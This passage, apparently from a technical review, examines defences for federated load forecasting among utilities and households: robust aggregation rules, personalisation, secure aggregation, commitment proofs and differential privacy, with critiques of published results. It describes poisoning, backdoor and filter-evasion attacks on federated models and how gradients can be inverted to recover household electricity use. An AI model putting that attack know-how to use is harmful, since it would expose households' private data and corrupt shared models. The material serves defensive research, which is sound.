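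Cao and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded for any number of malicious participants. The proof requires one local step per round, an error function that curves upwards everywhere, and trusted data from the same distribution as the participants' data. The bound grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of model parameters and $|D_0|$ is the number of trusted records. With a hundred trusted records, it therefore guarantees little for a model with tens of thousands of parameters, and ordinary neural networks don't meet the curvature condition.

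The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Cao and colleagues tested the rule on five image datasets and one of smartphone movement data, including against an attacker who knew the rule, the server's update and everyone else's updates. With fewer than 100 trusted examples and 60% of participants malicious, a digit classifier had an error rate of 4%, the same as with plain averaging and no attack. In the same study, an attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%.

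A utility could collect trusted data from meters that its engineers have tested, but a hundred hourly readings from one meter cover only four days. Cao and colleagues found that the method works if the trusted data do not differ too much from the participants' data, which for load forecasting probably means covering several seasons and types of customer. A utility with sound data whose update is 80 degrees from the server's would have a trust score of only 0.17. The tested meters must also be free of the fault, because if they run the same bad firmware, the server will steer the model to 1.2.

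The validation-weighted averaging that Sievers and colleagues tested on Australian homes is a simpler way to use trusted data.

### Sign-only updates for household forecasts

Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting*, applied majority voting to Ausgrid's half-hourly household readings from July 2012 to June 2013. They used 210 customers for training, shuffled the data and gave ten participants equal amounts. Their main model was a neural network that combines convolutional layers with a memory for sequences. They compared sign-only updates with plain averaging of gradients, under three kinds of attack:

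- **Poisoned data:** Bad participants add a disturbance to some of their training inputs. The attacker knows the data, the model and the training algorithm.
- **False updates:** Bad participants alter their updates to increase the model's error on test data.
- **Collusion:** Bad participants coordinate both methods.

Each figure in the table is the average forecast error (MAPE) over five runs.

| Bad participants | Poisoned data, mean | Poisoned data, signs | False updates, mean | False updates, signs | Collusion, mean | Collusion, signs |
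| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 10 | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 1 of 10 | 18.2% | 10.1% | 20.1% | 9.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2 of 10 | 25.7% | 12.2% | 27.1% | 10.8% | 19.3% | 11.2% |
| 3 of 10 | 38.9% | 17.3% | 42.2% | 14.1% | 34.0% | 14.0% |
| 4 of 10 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 39.5% | 16.4% |

Voting removed nearly all the damage from one bad participant and most of it from two or more. It did not raise MAPE when all participants were honest, and training took about 30% less time than with plain gradient averaging. Three participants with poisoned data raised the error by 78%, although Husnoo and colleagues describe the increases under attack as insignificant. Voting worked less well against poisoned data than against false updates, perhaps because ignoring an update's size removes much of a false update's effect, but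 poisoned data can still reverse an update's direction.

The attacks were fairly weak. A single false update can move a plain mean by any amount, but one bad participant only doubled the error. Coordinated attackers did less damage to the plain mean than the same number of uncoordinated ones. The paper describes no attack tuned to the voting rule and lists stronger attacks as future work. It also does not compare voting with a median, Krum or any other robust rule.

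Shuffling the customers also made the ten participants unusually alike, which favours voting. Updates from real retailers or regions would more often move a parameter in different directions.

The paper's guarantee against false updates holds only if fewer than a quarter of participants send them. That means at most two out of ten, so the tests with three and four went beyond it. The guarantee also weakens over time, because its limit on the error is multiplied by a number greater than 1 in every round. If that number is 1.1, the limit grows 45-fold in 40 rounds, about as many as the forecaster needed. The corresponding limit for poisoned data also grows every round.

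MAPE is the safest measure to take from this study, because its mean squared error and RMSE figures conflict. For plain averaging with three poisoned participants, the mean squared error is 0.73, whose square root is 0.86, but the reported RMSE is 1.24. Averaging over runs can't explain the difference, since the average RMSE can't exceed the square root of the average mean squared error.

The full scheme also adds random noise for privacy and encrypts the votes so that the server can add them up without reading them. Unlike in the unencrypted vote, a dishonest participant could therefore encrypt −1,000 instead of −1 and outvote the other nine. The paper describes no check that would prevent this.

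### A filter for power-quality data

Zhang and Sikdar, at the National University of Singapore, designed a simpler filter for models that classify disturbances in grid voltage. The server calculates the length of each returned model's parameter vector, drops the models with the longest and shortest vectors, and averages the rest. It then moves the shared model 10% of the way towards that average. They reason that many attackers enlarge their updates to outweigh honest ones, while a very short vector may come from a participant with too little data or a software fault.

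They tested it with ten participants holding 9,598 voltage signals in five classes. The mixture of classes varied widely between participants, which is harder and more realistic than giving each an equal random share. Without an attack, the model classified every test signal correctly, whether the server used six, eight or all ten participants per round.

The main test used an older attack, PoisonGAN, which uses generated data and enlarged updates to make the model mistake one kind of disturbance for another. This attacker did not know about the filter. The deception failed in every arrangement except the one where the attacker controlled three of the ten participants and the server used six per round. In that case, the model misclassified an average of 50% of the targeted signals. When the attacker controlled three participants and the server used eight per round, the model gave none of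 the targeted signals the attacker's label, but its accuracy on the other classes fell to 83%.

Zhang and Sikdar then built their own attack using knowledge of the filter. The attacker controlled two participants, and six took part in each round. The attack succeeded on an average of 77% of the targeted signals, compared with 20% when the server used a trimmed mean.

The filter's weakness is that it checks the length of a contribution but not its direction. If honest participants send a parameter of 0.15 and a bad one sends −0.15, all the lengths are equal and the filter cannot distinguish the bad one. Ordinary faults could get through in the same way. For example, a current sensor installed backwards reverses the sign of its readings without changing their size. Zhang and Sikdar tested only deliberate attacks, so their results do not show how often the filter would catch a faulty meter.

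## How much accuracy does the protection cost?

Federated learning can reduce accuracy even when every record is correct, because training on separate datasets usually works less well than training on the combined data. Robust aggregation can reduce it further by discarding valid updates that look unusual. Adding noise for privacy would lower accuracy further.

### Federated, pooled and local-only models on clean data

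Chen, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Initialization Is Critical*, compared federated and pooled training on half-hourly readings from London homes. Their models predict a home's next reading from its previous 48 and the weather. They trained the models on data from July 2013 to mid-January 2014 and tested them on the following month. The table shows the mean squared error for two kinds of neural network, an LSTM (which has a memory for sequences) and a Transformer (the type used in language models).

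| Homes | Network | Pooled | Federated | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Transformer | 0.0566 | 0.0720 | 27% |
| 15 | Transformer | 0.0749 | 0.1363 | 82% |
| 15 | LSTM | 0.0704 | 0.0897 | 27% |
| 30 | Transformer | 0.0573 | 0.1016 | 77% |
| 30 | LSTM | 0.0414 | 0.0576 | 39% |

Squaring the errors makes the gap look larger. In RMSE, the increases range from 13% to 35%. However, Chen and colleagues report each model's best test result from any point in training. The federated model's test error fluctuated considerably between rounds, so picking the best round afterwards probably understates its error. They also used a single random seed for all runs.

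The loss of accuracy was very uneven across homes. In the ten-home experiment, three homes accounted for 95% of the difference in error between federated and pooled training. One home's error more than doubled, from 0.034 to 0.078, while another's was slightly lower with federated training. Chen and colleagues attribute the overall gap to differences in how the homes respond to the same weather and in their daily routines.

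*On Electric Vehicle Energy Demand Forecasting and the Effect of Federated Learning* (2026) makes a three-way comparison on charging stations at four sites. The table gives the best result of each kind for the median charger, measured by MASE. This is the forecast's average error divided by that of a naive forecast, so lower is better.

| Site | Local-only | Federated | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
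| Dundee | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| FEUP (Porto) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Boulder | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Palo Alto | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

At every site, federated training had a higher error than pooled training, by 6% to 60%. In Boulder, a simple model trained on only one charger's data was also more accurate than the federated model. The local-only models were all classical statistical models, though, so a better local model might have done the same at the other sites.

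Some of the accuracy loss comes from the choice of model. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the best pooled model at every site. In Palo Alto, its error rose from 0.58 to 1.57 in the federated version, while the best federated neural network had an error of 0.63, almost the same as with pooled data (0.62). Most of the loss there therefore came from having to switch away from XGBoost, rather than from keeping the data apart. *Federated Learning for Early Prediction of EV Charging Demand* (2026) also reports a moderate loss for the best neural networks and a larger one for XGBoost and linear regression.

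The ranking differs in other comparisons. Turazza, Pietri and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Energy Availability in Local Energy Communities via LSTM Federated Learning*, found that pooled training did slightly better than federated training, and both did far better than local-only training. They used synthetic data based on Danish consumption. They also trained for only ten passes or rounds, so the local-only models may not have finished learning. *Exploring federated learning for energy consumption forecasting*, which also uses London meters, reports that the federated model unexpectedly beat both alternatives.

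A utility deciding whether to join a federation could also consider a model that somebody else has already trained. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), a general forecasting model beat the best local-only model in 84% of the 38 houses studied, without having trained on data from any of them.

### An honest utility that looks faulty

Suppose ten equally weighted utilities train a load model that includes a heating parameter, the extra load for each degree below 15 °C as a fraction of normal load. Nine serve a warm region and have almost no cold days in their records, so their updates leave this parameter at zero. The tenth serves a cold region where demand peaks in winter. Each degree below 15 °C adds 2% to its normal load, so its updates push the parameter towards 0.02.

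A plain mean moves the heating parameter a tenth as far each round as the winter-peaking utility's update alone would. But no other utility has data that push it back, so it eventually reaches 0.02. A trimmed mean discards that utility's value every round because it is the highest, so the parameter stays at zero. A median also keeps it at zero, as does Krum, which would select one of the nine similar updates.

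On a night at −5 °C, the filtered model underestimates the winter-peaking utility's demand by 40% of its normal load. At first, only this utility is affected, even though its data were correct, and it would do better with a model trained on its own records. The other nine are unaffected until they have an unusual freeze, when they would need the heating parameter too.

The server cannot distinguish this utility from one with faulty data by its update. If a clock fault made one of the summer-peaking utilities record July's air-conditioning load as January's, its data would also show demand rising in cold weather.

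Clipping shortens the unusual update instead of removing it, so the parameter still reaches 0.02, only more slowly. However, a faulty utility could push the parameter to a wrong value in the same way, because the other utilities have no cold-weather data to correct it.

### What filters lose when every participant is honest

Peng and colleagues measured this loss on handwritten digits with ten participants and a small neural network. A parameter $\beta$ controlled how unevenly the digits were spread across participants. At $\beta=5$, participants hold broadly similar mixtures, while at $\beta=0.01$, most of a participant's images show only one or two digits. The table gives test accuracy when all labels are correct. It also includes the rules FABA, which repeatedly drops the update furthest from the mean, and LFighter, which clusters updates and discards the cluster that appears to come from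 participants with wrong labels.

| $\beta$ | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 94.4% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| 1 | 94.4% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 0.1 | 94.1% | 92.5% | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| 0.05 | 94.7% | 93.2% | 89.8% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| 0.03 | 94.3% | 93.0% | 86.3% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| 0.01 | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |

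Filtering barely reduces accuracy when participants are alike. When they differ most, the trimmed mean lowers accuracy by more than 14 percentage points and centred clipping by about three. This is probably for the same reason as in the heating example. If only one participant has many sevens, the model learns to recognise a seven only from that participant's updates. Trimming removes those updates, while clipping only reduces their size.

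The tests on energy data described earlier showed no such loss, but neither was a hard test. Husnoo and colleagues had shuffled their customers, which made the participants alike. Zhang and Sikdar's task was so easy that the model classified every signal correctly with or without the filter. None of these experiments shows how much accuracy a federation of utilities in different climates would lose by using a filter.

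### When the plain mean does better despite wrong labels

Peng and colleagues also prove that under some conditions, the plain mean has a better error guarantee than the filters even when some participants have wrong labels. The result depends on three quantities:

- $\delta$ is the share of participants whose labels are poisoned.
- $A$ is the furthest that wrong labels can move a participant's gradient from the honest average.
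- $\xi$ is the furthest that any honest participant's gradient lies from that average, and so measures heterogeneity.

Error here means the squared length of the honest participants' average gradient, which is zero when no small change to the model would improve its fit to their data. After long training, the remaining error with a plain mean is at most of order $\delta^2A^2$. The table below gives the limits when honest participants differ so much that $A$ is about the same size as $\xi$. Its last two columns are in multiples of $\xi^2$ and leave out constants.

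| Rule | Order of the error | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mean | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9.0 |

When the poisoned share rises from one in ten to three in ten, the mean's limit grows 9-fold and the trimmed mean's 36-fold. The columns don't reliably show how the rules compare at a single value of $\delta$, because they omit constants that can be large. For ten participants, one of them poisoned, and a model with many parameters, the proof's limit for the trimmed mean, relative to the mean's, is 81 times what the table gives. These limits are worst-case guarantees, so the actual error may be far smaller.

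The mean does well here because wrong labels can shift it by at most $\delta A$. A filter can remove the poisoned update and still end up further than the mean from the honest average, because it also removes extreme but honest updates.

Peng and colleagues then prove a lower limit that applies to every method that ignores which participant sent which update. For any such method, there are cases in which the error is at least

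$$\frac{\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)}{8}$$

The proof constructs two cases that the server cannot tell apart, so the server's answer must be wrong in at least one, as in the earlier example of the honest company in a hot city. If $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, the plain mean matches this limit apart from a constant, so no filter can improve on it by more than that constant. If $A$ is much larger than $\xi$, the mean can be far worse than the limit. For example, when nine utilities report 1.0 and a faulty one reports 2.0, $\xi$ is zero and a median removes the whole error.

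This limit is consistent with the one Farhadkhani and colleagues proved for poisoned data, although theirs seems less favourable because it grows with $\delta$ instead of $\delta^2$. They measure heterogeneity as an average over honest participants, while $\xi$ is a maximum. If a share $\delta$ of the honest participants differ from the rest by $\xi$, the average is about $\delta\xi^2$, and the two limits agree.

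Utilities can take each company's identity into account. If an operator knows which company bought a faulty batch of meters, it can leave that company out, and the lower limit no longer applies.

### How the mean performed in experiments

Peng and colleagues tested the theory with one poisoned participant out of ten. They used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10), both with ten classes, and divided the images among the participants in three ways: evenly at random, moderately unevenly, and with each class held by a single participant. The poisoned participant either replaced each label $b$ with $9-b$ or chose the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability.

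The mean was clearly the best rule only when each class belonged to one participant, and even then its accuracy was well below that of training without an attack. When the data were split evenly, the mean was noticeably less accurate than the filters with a simple digit classifier, while with neural networks most rules came close to the accuracy of training without an attack. In the moderately uneven split of the photographs, the mean tied for best with FABA and LFighter.

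In the more detailed digit tests, a small change in $\beta$ reversed the ranking. With every label at the poisoned participant wrong, LFighter reached 94.0% and the mean 83.1% at $\beta=0.03$, but at $\beta=0.01$ the mean led by 85.1% to 81.6%. The mean did better when fewer labels were wrong, and it led at $\beta=0.05$ and below when 60% of the participant's labels were flipped.

In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the trimmed mean did not beat the plain mean in any of the 36 combinations of $\beta$ and flipping rate. By contrast, Yin and colleagues' trimmed mean recovered most of the 17 percentage points that the plain mean lost under the same attack. In Peng and colleagues' most even split, that attack reduced the plain mean's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, so the filter had almost nothing to recover. The two groups used different networks and training procedures, so a utility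 would need to measure how much wrong labels harm its own model before assuming that a filter is worth the lost accuracy.

### Does the result apply to forecasting?

The theory requires a limit on $A$, and the proof that one exists relies on the form of a classifier's gradient. A softmax classifier gives each class a probability, and a record's gradient is the input multiplied by the differences between these probabilities and the label. The differences lie between −1 and 1, so the gradient is never more than twice as long as the input, however wrong the label is.

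A forecaster that trains on squared error has no such limit. Its gradient is proportional to the difference between forecast and reading, so a larger false reading can produce a larger gradient. In the example of ten utilities with a true value of 1.0, a faulty utility that reports 2.0 has $A=1$ and shifts the mean by 0.1. If it reports 1,001 because someone entered watts as kilowatts, $A$ is 1,000 and the mean shifts by 100. A range check that discards readings above 2.0 brings $A$ back to at most 1. Training on absolute error would also help, because the gradient would then depend only on whether the false reading is above or below the forecast.

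A forecaster's inputs are past readings, so in the London forecaster each false reading serves once as the value to predict and 48 times as an input. But Peng and colleagues' proof covers only wrong labels on otherwise sound records. Range checks limit the inputs too, but they do not ensure that $A$ is as small as $\xi$, the condition that favours the mean.

In the digit experiments, $\xi$ came close to $A$ only when each participant held a single class. Utilities differ in climate and customers, but it is unknown whether they differ that much. A federation could estimate $\xi$ and $A$ by computing each participant's gradient on verified records, corrupting some of those records in realistic ways, and recomputing the gradients.

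Theft detection fits the theory better because it is a classification task, and an inspector's mistake changes the label but not the meter data. A company that has never caught a thief has only "honest" labels, much like a participant with one class. If its partners have plenty of theft cases, a plain mean may be the better choice against accidental labelling mistakes, although it offers no protection against false updates.

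### Making honest updates more alike

Peng and colleagues mention two techniques that reduce the differences between updates before the server filters them. One is bucketing, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed in 2022. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups, and applies its filter to the group averages. Averaging cancels some of the differences between honest updates, but one bad update contaminates its group's average. If ten utilities are split into five pairs and three of the utilities are bad, those three land in different pairs two-thirds of the time, which contaminates three of the five averages. Without bucketing, seven of the ten updates would be sound, so a median would still have a sound majority.

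Nearest-neighbour mixing comes from *Fixing by Mixing*, by Allouah and colleagues. If at most $f$ of $n$ participants are bad, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including that update itself, and then applies the filter. In the earlier example, seven sound utilities send values from 0.85 to 1.15 and three bad ones send enormous numbers. The plain median is 1.075. After mixing, each of the seven sound values becomes 1.00, and so does the median.

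Mixing helps less against bad updates that resemble sound ones. If the three bad utilities all send 1.15, the highest sound value, the plain median is again 1.075, but the median after mixing is about 1.1.

Neither technique helps the winter-peaking utility. Bucketing in pairs halves its update to the heating parameter and mixing reduces it to a ninth, but the result is still the highest value, so the trimmed mean removes it. Both techniques work when honest participants all differ somewhat, because averaging brings their updates closer together. They cannot make the server accept information that only one participant has, because the server is designed to withstand one participant that sends false information.

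A better starting model can also bring updates closer together. Chen and colleagues trained a model on five homes outside the federation and used it as the starting point for fifteen other homes. The Transformer's error fell from 0.136 to 0.093, and the homes' models differed less from each other in most rounds. These smaller differences should make bad updates easier to recognise, although the paper does not test that. Too much of this early training made the result worse.

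Their other method has the homes train one after another, each starting from the previous home's model, before the server averages all the models. It reduced the same error to 0.085, but it is risky with contaminated data. With five equally weighted homes in a round, the first home's change to the model has a weight of 1 instead of 0.2, because the other four build on it. Those four may partly undo a bad change, but a filter that compares the five models might not detect it, because all five would contain it.

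### Separate models for different utilities

The server can also train a separate model for each group of similar participants, so an unusual utility gets a different model instead of having its update deleted. Chen and colleagues cite earlier load forecasters that group users with similar load patterns. But smaller groups dilute contamination less. In a group of three equal utilities, a faulty one has a third of the weight. The winter-peaking utility would be alone in its group, which is the same as local-only training.

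Personalised training, in which each participant has its own model alongside the shared one, is another option. Qu, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Residential Load Forecasting*, use a method called Ditto, in which participant $k$ looks for the model $v_k$ that minimises

$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w\rVert^2$$

Here $F_k$ is the error on the participant's own data, $w$ is the shared model, and a larger $\lambda$ again keeps the two models closer together. If $F_k$ is half the squared distance from the participant's best value $x_k$, the solution is $(x_k+\lambda w)/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.25$, the winter-peaking utility gets a heating parameter of 0.016 even if the filtered shared model has zero. Its shortfall at −5 °C falls from 40% of normal load to 8%. But a faulty utility whose readings average 2.0 when the shared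 value is 1.0 gets 1.8, so it keeps most of its fault.

Qu and colleagues tested this on uncontaminated data from 14 homes in British Columbia. The average RMSE fell from 0.140 with the shared model to 0.080 with the personalised ones. The error fell by 42% to 45% in every home. This is surprisingly uniform, because unusual homes should gain more from personalisation than typical ones. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a shared model that was poorly trained for everyone. The paper includes no local-only model, so it can't show whether the homes needed federation at all. The local retraining results from Australia have the same gap.

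Bose, Zhang and Kim (2024), in *Addressing Heterogeneity in Federated Load Forecasting with Personalization Layers*, tested a method in which each participant keeps some layers of the neural network to itself and shares the rest. It outperformed both ordinary federated learning and local-only training on three building datasets. The server still has to combine the shared layers, so those layers still need a filter, and an honest participant with unusual data can still lose its influence on them.

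## Do privacy protections hide contamination from the server?

Most filters compare individual updates, so they work only if the server can read them. But a server that can read a household's update can often work out the household's electricity use from it. The standard remedy is secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. This protects the households but also hides any contaminated update.

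### What an update reveals

Half-hourly load data show when people are at home and, as Zhang and Sikdar note, which appliances they use. Keeping the readings on the meter protects them only if nobody can recover them from the updates. With a very simple model, recovering them is easy. Suppose a forecaster predicts the next reading $y$ from the last one $x$ as $wx+b$, and trains on the squared error of one record at a time. Its gradients are

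$$g_b = 2(wx+b-y), \qquad g_w = 2(wx+b-y)\,x$$

so $g_w/g_b = x$. The server already knows $w$ and $b$, because it sent them, and can then solve for $y$. If $w=0.5$, $b=0.2$ and a meter returns $g_b=0.4$ and $g_w=0.8$, the last reading was 2.0 kW and the next one was 1.0 kW.

For larger networks, an attacker starts with invented readings, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts the readings until that gradient matches the real one. In *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning for Residential Short-Term Load Forecasting*, ten such adjustments were enough to recover load data accurately.

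In *TS-Inverse*, Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) improved this attack for load series, partly by favouring reconstructions that repeat at regular intervals. They tested it on London smart-meter data, where each record held one day of readings to learn from and one day to forecast. Their error score runs from 0 for an exact copy to 2. When the forecaster was a plain convolutional network, the attack reconstructed both days from a single record's gradient with an error below 0.0001. A more complex convolutional network that randomly switches off neurons during training was harder to attack, with errors of 0.19 for the first day and 0.11 for the second. When four records shared one gradient, the errors rose to 0.47 and 0.25 at best. The attack recovered little more than the trend from networks with a recurrent memory throughout.

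These conditions favour the attacker, who also had similar data to learn from. A company that makes several training passes over thousands of customers' records should reveal much less about any one customer, so the risk is greatest when each meter is a participant.

Sending less detailed updates protects privacy only partly. On another electricity dataset, the errors of an attack that learns from example gradients rose from 0.07 and 0.04 on full gradients to 0.32 and 0.18 when participants sent only the signs of their gradients. The sign-only updates that Husnoo and colleagues use are therefore not private without further protection.

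### Adding up updates without reading them

Bonawitz and colleagues introduced the usual form of secure aggregation in 2017. As Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) explain in *RoFL*, participant $i$ adds a random mask $r_i$ to its update $w_i$ and sends

$$w_i + r_i \bmod q$$

where "mod $q$" means that numbers wrap round to zero at $q$, like hours on a clock. The participants agree on the masks in advance so that they cancel in the sum.

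Suppose three utilities send loads in tenths, with $q=100$. A and B have the correct value of 10, while C has a fault and sends 20. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts.

| Utility | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | +37, +81 | 28 |
| B | 10 | −37, +54 | 27 |
| C | 20 | −81, −54 | 85 |
| Sum | 40 | 0 | 140, which wraps to 40 |

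The server learns that the sum is 40 and the mean is 13.3. It can't tell whether C is faulty or three sound utilities had updates of 13, 13 and 14. The 85 that C sent doesn't help, because C's masks could have turned any update into 85. A median needs the three separate values, Krum needs the distances between them, and a trust score needs each update's direction. The server can't work out any of these from the sum.

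Encrypting the network connections doesn't fix C's update either. It stops outsiders from reading or altering an update in transit, but C's was already wrong when C sent it.

If C loses its connection before sending anything, the masks it shares with A and B do not cancel, and the server gets 55 instead of 20. The protocol therefore lets the remaining participants help the server reconstruct and remove C's masks. However, it does not ensure that participants apply their masks correctly. Lycklama and colleagues point out that participants can use inconsistent masks to produce any result, so the basic protocol gives a Byzantine participant an extra way to spoil the model.

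Secure aggregation also protects less in a small federation. If utilities A, B and C are the only members, A and B can share their updates with each other, subtract them from the sum and obtain C's.

### Proving that an update is small

A server can limit the damage without reading the updates if participants prove that theirs are within a permitted size. RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, does this with commitments, which work like sealed envelopes: a participant cannot change the number inside, and the server cannot read it. For each parameter, the participant sends a commitment $g^{w_i}h^{r_i}$, where $g$ and $h$ are public. Multiplying the commitments adds the numbers inside them:

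$$\prod_i g^{w_i}h^{r_i} = g^{\sum_i w_i}\,h^{\sum_i r_i}$$

The server can remove the combined mask and recover the sum. Each participant also attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its numbers are within the limit, and the server discards any update whose proof fails.

These proofs make clipping possible under secure aggregation. In the earlier example of ten utilities, a limit of 0.2 kept the shared value at 1.02, whether the tenth utility had faulty readings or sent a false update. The server can now enforce the same limit without seeing who sent what. A similar proof would stop a participant from entering −1,000 instead of −1 in the encrypted votes of Husnoo and colleagues.

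The proofs take a lot of computing. For a model with about 262,000 parameters, producing them took 154 seconds on a powerful machine and 477 seconds on a small one with two processors and 2 GB of memory. The upload grew from about 1 MB to 51 MB. This would probably be difficult for smart meters but manageable for a company's computers.

The server can save time by checking a random sample of parameters, which it chooses only after participants have committed to their updates. If at least 0.5% of the parameters in a bad update exceed the limit, a sample of about 3,700 parameters will miss them all at most about once in 100 million attempts. The table shows the time per training round with 48 participants and a limit on each parameter.

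| Parameters | Secure aggregation alone | With proofs | With sampled proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19,000 | 2 s | 122 s | 20 s |
| 62,000 | 2 s | 251 s | 38 s |
| 273,000 | 21 s | 2,216 s (extrapolated) | 131 s |

Sampling doesn't reduce the amount of data sent, which stayed at about 25 times that of secure aggregation alone. It also doesn't work for a limit on the update's overall length, because that limit applies to the sum of the squared parameters, and a single huge parameter can make the sum wrap round to a small number. With $q=100$, for example, the square of 10 counts as 0.

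In tests with image classifiers, a single participant among 30 or 40 could plant a backdoor in one round by enlarging its update 30-fold or 100-fold. Limiting the length of updates prevented this. With the limit in place, when backdoors targeted common kinds of image, participants that only poisoned their data were at least 60% as successful as those that sent false updates. The proofs therefore remove much of the advantage of making up an update, but they do not show whether the data behind it are correct.

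The update lengths that participants report to set the limit can reveal some contamination. Honest updates shrink as training proceeds, so Lycklama and colleagues recommend setting the limit at 1.5 times the median reported length. They consider the loss of privacy from reporting lengths marginal. In the ten-utility example with a plain mean, the shared value settles at 1.1, so nine utilities would report a length of 0.1 and the faulty one 0.9. An engineer could investigate the 0.9, since a utility with faulty meters has no reason to lie about its length, but an attacker could avoid notice by reporting 0.1.

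RoFL also has to abandon the round when it detects inconsistent masks, so a persistent attacker could keep holding up training. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that finishes the round anyway and leaves bad participants able only to misreport within the permitted range. It needs three exchanges of messages per sum, whereas an earlier protocol with the same guarantee needs 9 to 13 for 1,000 participants. The paper's performance tests assume that at most 5% of participants are malicious, but one malicious company in a federation of ten is already 10%.

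### Filtering updates that nobody can read

Multiparty computation can in principle run any filter on hidden updates. Each participant splits its update into random-looking shares and sends one to each of several servers. The servers can add updates without communicating, because each just adds the shares it holds. But they have to exchange messages to compare two updates.

Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain why private comparisons take so much computation. An ordinary sorting program takes different steps depending on the numbers, so anyone watching the steps would learn something about the numbers. A private version must always take as many steps as the worst case requires. For a median over ten utilities and the 66,565-parameter network mentioned earlier, comparing every pair of values for each parameter would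 take about 3 million private comparisons per round. Krum would need only 45 distances, but each involves all 66,565 parameters. Lesaignoux and colleagues list existing systems that compute variants of Krum or trust scores privately.

Multiparty computation also requires servers whose operators will not conspire to combine their shares. Lycklama and colleagues report that organisations have struggled to arrange this. It may be easier for utilities, since a regulator, a network operator and a university could each run a server.

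Lesaignoux and colleagues chose a different compromise, in which the server reads all the updates, drops those that point in an unusual direction, and proves to everyone else that it applied the filter correctly. Accuracy fell by less than 4% on average under attack, and producing and checking the proofs took minutes. This suits companies that would let an operator see their updates but want to audit what it does with them, though it doesn't protect households' privacy from the operator.

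An approach with less overhead uses secure aggregation within small groups and then filters the group averages. As with bucketing, one bad update then contaminates its whole group's average. Suppose twelve utilities are split randomly into four groups of three, and ten send a value of 1.0 while two contaminated ones send 2.0. The contaminated two will be in different groups 82% of the time, and the median of the group averages is then 1.17, no better than the plain mean of all twelve.

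Larger groups give more privacy but weaken the filter. Even if only 1% of meters are bad, most groups of a hundred will contain at least one, so most of the averages that reach the filter will be contaminated.

### Secure aggregation for thirty Irish households

The 2024 paper on private load forecasting tested multiparty computation on half-hourly readings from 30 Irish households. The researchers chose the households at random from a cluster with similar consumption, so they differ less from one another than customers in general do. The table shows how long it took to combine one round of updates.

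| Arrangement | Time per round |
| --- | --- |
| All 30 households send shares to three outside servers | 1.08 s |
| Each household combines with two neighbours in a ring | 0.16 s |
| All 30 households compute the sum together | 488.41 s |
| Random groups of three, four or five households | 0.16 s, 0.25 s, 0.39 s |

Who does the computing matters far more than the cryptography. The work ran on eight desktop-class computers with fast connections. Some acted as several households at once, which lengthened the slowest time. The figures also assume that the software can read each parameter as one number. The version used needed three, which would make it two to three times slower.

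Secure addition should not reduce forecast accuracy, because it gives the same sum as ordinary addition, apart from rounding. With the simplest neural network, the mean squared error was 0.0526 for ordinary federated averaging and 0.0524 for randomly changing groups.

In the poisoning test, three of the 30 households added 0.2 to the parameters they sent in every round. With random groups and no filter, the error had risen by only 9% after more than 1,000 rounds. Federated averaging did worse. The paper attributes the protection to the changing groups, which prevent attackers from spreading their parameters consistently.

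However, random grouping does not reduce the attackers' average influence. About 28% of groups of three would include at least one attacker, and each attacker would have a third of the weight in its group instead of a thirtieth in the whole federation. A more likely explanation is that households left out of a round continue training on their own clean data, which repairs the damage, as in the earlier experiments on local training. Households with faulty meters would not benefit from that training.

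### Clipping and noise

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the shared model can still reveal something about the data behind it. Differential privacy limits this. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two federations that differ in one participant's data, and let $M$ be the training procedure. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible models $S$,

$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

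A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. The usual method is to clip each update to a maximum length $\tau$, sum the clipped updates, and add random noise proportional to $\tau$.

The same inequality limits the effect of contamination. If one participant's data are contaminated, any harmful outcome becomes at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, ignoring $\delta$. With $\varepsilon=1$, a 1% chance of a useless model could rise to 2.7%. With three contaminated participants, the factor is $e^3$ and the chance could reach 20%. With six, as in the earlier firmware fault, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The same happens if $\varepsilon$ applies to single records instead of whole participants, because a utility with faulty meters contributes thousands of bad records.

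Lycklama and colleagues expect noise to also weaken backdoors that depend on rare inputs, because it makes unusual examples harder for a model to memorise. They did not test this.

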